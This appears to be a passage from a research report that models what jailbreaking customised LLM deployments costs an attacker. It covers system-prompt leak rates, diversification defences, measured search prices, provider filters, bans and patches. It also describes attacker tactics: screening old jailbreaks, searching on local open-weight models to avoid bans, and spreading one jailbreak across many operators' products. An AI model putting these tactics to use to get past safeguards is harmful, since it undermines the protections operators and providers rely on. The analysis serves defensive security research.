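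System prompts also leak outside OpenAI's store. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 200 applications on each of six commercial platforms. Overall, 89% leaked their prompts, with rates ranging from 81% to 93.5% by platform. About 52% of the applications that leaked had instructions not to. The researchers usually had no access to the real prompt, so they either asked the developer to confirm the text or required consistent answers in at least seven of ten attempts, which two people then checked. This makes the figures fairly trustworthy, though a model could in principle repeat the same invented prompt ten times.

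The slightly lower rate doesn't show that protection has improved, because the studies used different platforms, attacks and standards of proof. Work on newer models is no more encouraging. *Just Ask* (2026) reports recovering parts of the system prompt from all 41 models tested, although it scored the results by how well repeated extractions agreed. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) tested models by placing a secret in the system prompt and telling them to protect it. The paper doesn't present the result as a rate for language models in general, or as proof that models would leak more sensitive information as readily.

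System prompts are harder to extract when they are longer and more structured, and when the service hides part of the model's output, according to *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026). An elaborate business agent's instructions may therefore stay secret longer than a simple chatbot's.

It is less clear how much a leaked prompt helps an attacker jailbreak the deployment. An attacker who has the prompt can copy the deployment if its base model is open-weight, then search for jailbreaks in private. But when Park and colleagues ran one such search with the operator's persona in place, it did no better than a search on the default model. A leak more clearly helps an attacker when the prompt contains the defence itself. Yang and colleagues found that 0.8% of the applications that leaked their prompts had included rules for detecting jailbreaks. An attacker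 can learn from those rules what to avoid.

Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows how a system works and keep only a small key secret. By that standard, a hidden system prompt is a poor secret, because it has to be in the model's input during every conversation with the people it is meant to be hidden from. PGP-Guard's key is a better secret because it never appears in the model's input, so no user can get the model to reveal it.

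### What diversification can and cannot stop

Diversification works best against attacks that depend on the details it changes. Rearranging a program's memory can stop an attack that relies on a particular piece of data being stored in a known place. It doesn't help if the program fails to check passwords, because every variant has the same mistake.

Jailbreaks seem to vary in a similar way. The suffixes that GCG finds depend heavily on one model's weights, and ordinary fine-tuning already disables roughly half of them, so deliberate changes to the weights might disable more. Persuasion is closer to the forgotten password check. In the AgentBeats competition, the same few methods worked on agents with quite different jobs, and it is hard to see how rearranging the weights could make a model harder to persuade while leaving its behaviour unchanged. PGP complicates the comparison because its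 prompts read like ordinary language, yet PGP-Guard stopped most of them.

The evidence for diversification in ordinary computing is weaker than its appeal suggests, even against the kinds of attack it suits. In *Application of Cybernetics and Control Theory for a New Paradigm in Cybersecurity* (2013), Adams, Hitefield and colleagues reviewed moving-target defence, in which a system keeps changing so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. They found that most of the research relied on the sound intuition that moving targets are harder to hit, but lacked the mathematics to measure how much harder.

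Ciocarlie and colleagues give four reasons why these defences are still not widely used. The changes have to come faster than attackers can adapt, often within seconds. The defences require scarce expertise, and a scheme designed for one system rarely suits another. Nobody has a practical general method for deciding what to vary and how often, taking into account the lost speed and compatibility.

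PGP-Guard can't change nearly that fast. Changing the key requires fine-tuning the model again, which took Tan and colleagues about 45 minutes on eight high-end GPUs for each 7-billion-parameter model and more than 90 minutes for each 13-billion-parameter model. An operator could perhaps do that every month, but not between an attacker's attempts. The defence is therefore better suited to blocking jailbreaks prepared elsewhere than to stopping someone who is already probing the deployment.

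A system prompt is much quicker to replace. A language model can write a new one in seconds, and an operator could choose one at random for each conversation. An attacker would then sometimes meet a different prompt from the one the jailbreak was built for, but could resend the same jailbreak in new conversations until it worked.

Frequent changes also leave little time for testing, and an untested prompt is risky because even a harmless job role can make a jailbreak much more successful. The operator would need to screen every new prompt before using it, perhaps with Helm and colleagues' quick test. But screening for strength tends to select the same few defences, as the 10 matching choices out of 21 showed, so an operator who wants variety has to decide how much strength to give up.

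## What variation between deployments does to an attacker's costs

If customisation breaks some jailbreaks, an attacker who wants to reach many deployments needs more resources. How much more depends on the retained share, how hard it is to repair a broken jailbreak, and what the provider does when it notices the attack.

### Reaching every deployment

Let *C* be the cost of finding a jailbreak on the base model, *N* the number of deployments, *r* the retained share and *a* the cost of adapting the jailbreak to a deployment where it fails. The costs can be in money, hours or queries. If trying the jailbreak costs nothing, reaching all *N* deployments costs

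*C* + (1 − *r*)*Na*.

An attacker who started afresh on each deployment would spend *NC*. If, for illustration, *N* = 100, *r* = 0.4 and *a* = 0.1*C*, the original jailbreak works on 40 deployments and needs adapting for the other 60. The total is *C* + 60 × 0.1*C* = 7*C*, compared with 100*C* for 100 separate searches.

If the deployments were identical, one jailbreak would work on all of them and the total cost would be *C*. In this example, customisation therefore multiplies the attacker's cost by seven, not by the hundred expected under the hypothesis. The table shows the total cost for other invented values, still with 100 deployments.

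| Cost of adapting | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.4 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1*C* | 10*C* | 7*C* | 3*C* |
| 0.5*C* | 46*C* | 31*C* | 11*C* |
| *C* | 91*C* | 61*C* | 21*C* |

As *a* approaches *C*, the total for *r* = 0.4 approaches 61*C*. Adapting the jailbreak then saves nothing over a new search, and the attacker gains only from the 40 deployments where the original still works. The total can't exceed 61*C*, because the attacker can start a new search whenever adapting would take more effort.

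In this model, the cost of adapting, *a*, can matter more than the retained share, *r*. Cutting *r* from 0.4 to 0.1 raises the total from 7*C* to 10*C* if *a* stays at 0.1*C*, while raising *a* from 0.1*C* to *C* raises the total from 7*C* to 61*C* if *r* stays at 0.4. Most of the transfer experiments measured something close to *r* but did not measure anything close to *a*.

*JailbreakSkill* (2026) describes a rough analogue, an attack system that keeps a library of reusable techniques. In the first stage of testing, the system made about 3.1 calls to a language model to write the attacks for each test case. That is 8% to 43% as many as four other automatic methods, which made between 7.2 and 38.8. These counts exclude queries to the target, and the methods also differ in ways other than reuse. Adapting an attack to an operator's deployment may also be harder than reusing a technique. Park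 and colleagues found that rerunning the same search on the deployment doesn't always help, so an attacker may sometimes need a different kind of attack.

*TRACE* (2026) gives a formula that researchers could use to measure how customisation affects an attacker's costs. If an attacker spends an average of *b* per harmful request, the expected cost of each success is *b*/ASR, where ASR is the attack success rate. Dividing this cost on a defended model by the cost on the undefended one shows how much the defence adds. The same ratio could compare a customised deployment with its base model. Suppose an attack uses 20 queries per request and succeeds on 50% of requests to the base model but 10% of requests to the deployment. Each success then takes an average of 40 queries on the base model and 200 on the deployment, a ratio of 5. The ratio could fall below 1 if customisation had weakened the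 model's refusals.

### What a search costs

For *C* itself, there are measured prices. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested frontier models for the research organisation FAR.AI in June and July 2026. They assembled 1,000 random combinations from 67 jailbreak techniques and looked for "universal" jailbreaks, meaning ones that worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a field such as explosives or hacking. (The word refers to requests, not deployments.)

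Total spending per universal jailbreak found was about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For those two, it estimates with 95% confidence that finding one this way would cost at least $14,200, if one exists.

These prices cover only the queries made by an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. They exclude labour and lost accounts. The $14,200 figure applies only to fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues excluded searches that adapt to the model's responses, which cost more to run but can work better against the strongest models.

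Variation between deployments multiplies the cost of breaking the base model, so it adds little protection when that cost is low. At $58 per search, 100 separate searches would cost $5,800, so even complete variation would be a weak deterrent. At $14,200 per search, 100 searches would cost $1.42 million, while 7*C* would be about $99,000.

An attacker's costs also depend on how they test candidate jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues compared testing every candidate thoroughly with first trying each one on eight requests and dropping the weak ones. Screening cut the median cost across five fields from $925 to $164 on Grok 4.5 and from about $3,300 to $393 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker could screen old jailbreaks against a new deployment in the same way before paying to adapt any of them.

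### Using several jailbreaks

Instead of repairing one jailbreak, an attacker can collect several. If each works on 40% of deployments and their failures are independent, five of them cover

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%.

Running five searches instead of one saves the attacker most when adapting a jailbreak is expensive. If *a* = *C*, five searches plus adaptations for the remaining eight deployments cost about 13*C*, compared with 61*C* for one search plus adaptations. If *a* = 0.1*C*, the total falls only from 7*C* to 5.8*C*.

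However, the failures are unlikely to be independent, because a deployment with a strict system prompt will probably resist many more jailbreaks than one with a lax prompt. Suppose each jailbreak works on 70% of one half of the deployments and 10% of the other half. The average is still 40%, but at least one of five jailbreaks works on nearly all of the first half and only 41% of the second, or 70% overall. If all five fail on the same deployments, together they work on no more deployments than one does. Helm and colleagues found a wide range of success rates across system prompts, which suggests that deployments differ in this way, although their judge probably exaggerated the differences.

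Jailbreaks can also fail together because they are variations on one idea. Timm and colleagues allow for this in their more detailed cost estimates by measuring how many techniques each pair of jailbreaks shares. If *n* equally effective jailbreaks all have the same overlap ρ with one another, the formula reduces to

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Five jailbreaks with an overlap of 0.5 therefore count as about 1.7 distinct ones. Shared techniques are only a proxy for shared failures, though, because the same filter could stop two jailbreaks that have no techniques in common.

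### When one deployment is enough

The sums are different for an attacker who wants forbidden content and needs only one deployment to provide it. Suppose there are 20 deployments, and each independently has a 7% chance of failing to refuse. The chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.93²⁰ ≈ 77%.

Now suppose that without customisation all 20 would behave identically, with a single 10% chance that the jailbreak works on all of them. Customisation would then protect the average operator but help this attacker, because it lowers each operator's risk from 10% to 7% and raises the attacker's chance of getting the content from 10% to 77%.

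The result is weaker if the deployments' failures are correlated. If all 20 deployments always fail together, the attacker's chance is 7%, however many deployments the attacker tries. For an intermediate case, suppose all the deployments refuse the same four-fifths of the attacker's requests, and each independently has a 35% chance of answering any of the rest. The average failure rate is still 7%, but the chance that at least one deployment answers a given request is only about 20%. Some correlation is likely because deployments of one model share most of their safety training.

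Uneven deployments have the opposite effect, because one badly configured product can matter more to this attacker than all the others together. If one of the 20 fails 80% of the time and the other 19 fail about 3% of the time, the average is again 7%, but the attacker's chance of breaking at least one rises to about 89% if failures are independent.

The attacker also isn't limited to one base model. Timm and colleagues found that the cost of a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between frontier models, and they warn that people stopped by one model could look for another. An attacker who only wants the content may find it easier to switch to a weaker model than to look for a weak deployment of a strong one. This depends on the subject, since the random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons on any of the four newest models tested.

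### Filters that all deployments share

The cost model so far leaves out the provider, whose measures can raise an attacker's costs for every operator's deployment at once or for only one account. The table shows how widely each measure applies.

| Measure | On a model the provider hosts | On downloaded open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's filter | All operators whose traffic passes through it | Absent unless the operator runs one |
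| Patch to the model or filter | All operators on the updated version | Only operators who install it |
| Ban on one user | That user's account with one operator | Up to the operator |
| Ban on an organisation | One operator and all its users | Not available to the developer |

According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, whichever operator sends them. Anthropic runs classifiers alongside Claude Fable 5 that block dangerous cybersecurity requests, in addition to safety training, access controls and later monitoring. An operator's system prompt doesn't remove these filters.

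A shared filter adds a one-time cost for the attacker. If finding a way past it costs *F* and the method works everywhere, the total becomes *C* + *F* + (1 − *r*)*Na*. With *F* = 10*C*, the total in the earlier example rises from 7*C* to 17*C*, but each further deployment costs no more than before. If all 100 operators had unrelated filters that each cost *C* to beat, the filters would add 100*C*. But few operators could build a filter as strong as the provider's. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results in their tests to more than a year of work on layered safeguards.

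These filters mostly target people seeking dangerous content. OpenAI says it currently blocks individual users for suspicious biological or chemical activity, and its *Cybersecurity checks* describes separate monitoring for models with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers don't cover fraud and scams, and the company says it doesn't intend to stop people from extracting Claude's system prompt. An attacker who persuades a bank's assistant to disclose a customer's balance may never ask for anything these filters target, so protection against that kind of attack depends much more on the operator.

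Shared filters can also vary between customers. OpenAI offers approved life-science customers a less restricted service and has a similar programme for cybersecurity work. A product built on that access could be the weak deployment that someone seeking restricted content needs, although OpenAI ties its cybersecurity approvals to a particular person or service.

### Bans and repeated attempts

Bans make it harder to search for a jailbreak because a search usually takes many failed attempts. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes an automated search that took about 660,000 queries and set off so many warnings that many real services would have banned the account.

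Other attacks are much less visible to the target's provider. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attacks under the same limits on queries to the target. Across five models, an attack called ReNeLLM needed an average of 3.9 queries per harmful request, while Best-of-N, which keeps sending random variations of a prompt, needed 42.5. ReNeLLM saves queries by first rewriting its prompts many times with another model, which the target's provider never sees. The paper's own attack succeeded on 85% of requests to GPT-5 within 20 queries.

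An attacker can also search for jailbreaks on a model other than the target, and nobody can ban them from one running on their own computer. A guest on CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* described jailbreaks that he found on small open-weight models and that then worked on frontier systems. Tan and colleagues point out that attackers targeting fine-tuned open models can download ready-made fine-tuned versions to practise on.

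Bans make it harder to find a jailbreak than to spread one. Suppose a provider bans a user after 50 suspicious requests. A search that needs 5,000 such requests would use up 100 accounts, but trying the finished jailbreak once on each of 100 operators' products would not trigger a ban on any of them. To detect this, the provider would have to link the attempts across products.

Current systems make it difficult for a provider to recognize the same attacker across deployments. OpenAI recommends that operators send a scrambled identifier for each user but doesn't require it, and Anthropic also leaves the choice to the operator. Each operator creates its own identifiers, so one person can appear as unrelated users on two products. A provider could still notice the same unusual text arriving through many operators, unless the attacker rewords it.

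Without user identifiers, the penalty can apply to the whole operator. OpenAI says that an organisation whose traffic repeatedly reaches high risk levels gets a warning, and loses access to GPT-5 if the requests continue, usually for more than seven days. Anthropic likewise ties its warnings to activity across a customer's API account. This gives operators a reason to police their users, but it also means that an attacker without a working jailbreak might get a company cut off by sending enough forbidden requests through its assistant.

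Mistaken bans show how disruptive losing access could be. In April 2026, Anthropic suspended a company with more than 60 accounts, apparently because of a false alarm, and later restored its access, Tom's Hardware reported.

The number of bans is weak evidence of how much they slow attackers down. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million banned accounts in the second half of 2024, but that total covers every kind of violation, and a banned user may be able to open another account. OpenAI tells operators to prevent this, so a ban's effectiveness depends partly on each operator's sign-up process.

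### Patches

A patch can stop a known jailbreak on every hosted deployment at once. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way past Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), within about two weeks the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one did.

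Variation and patching can reinforce each other. In the original example, the attacker spends 7*C* to reach 100 deployments, or 0.07*C* each. If a patch arrives after the first ten, the attacker has spent 1.6*C*, or 0.16*C* each, and must spend more to continue. Each time the jailbreak fails on a deployment, the attacker needs time to adapt it and may alert the provider, which makes an early patch more likely. Variation that only delays an attacker is therefore more useful when the provider responds quickly.

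However, replacing a patched jailbreak may not take much effort. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly because providers block them, so they rebuilt the underlying techniques in new wording. The effort needed to recover from a patch may then be closer to *a* than to *C*. Some weaknesses take a long time to fix, and Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks allows a higher rating for those with no quick remedy. Reporting a jailbreak doesn't always lead to a quick fix either. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relays a researcher's complaint in December that a jailbreak still worked on the company's chatbots, months after he and others had described several in July.

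The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version but can't replace the copies that operators already have. To switch, an operator with a fine-tuned model would have to repeat the fine-tuning and test the product again. Some operators will not do this, so a jailbreak found on the old weights can remain useful as long as anyone runs them.
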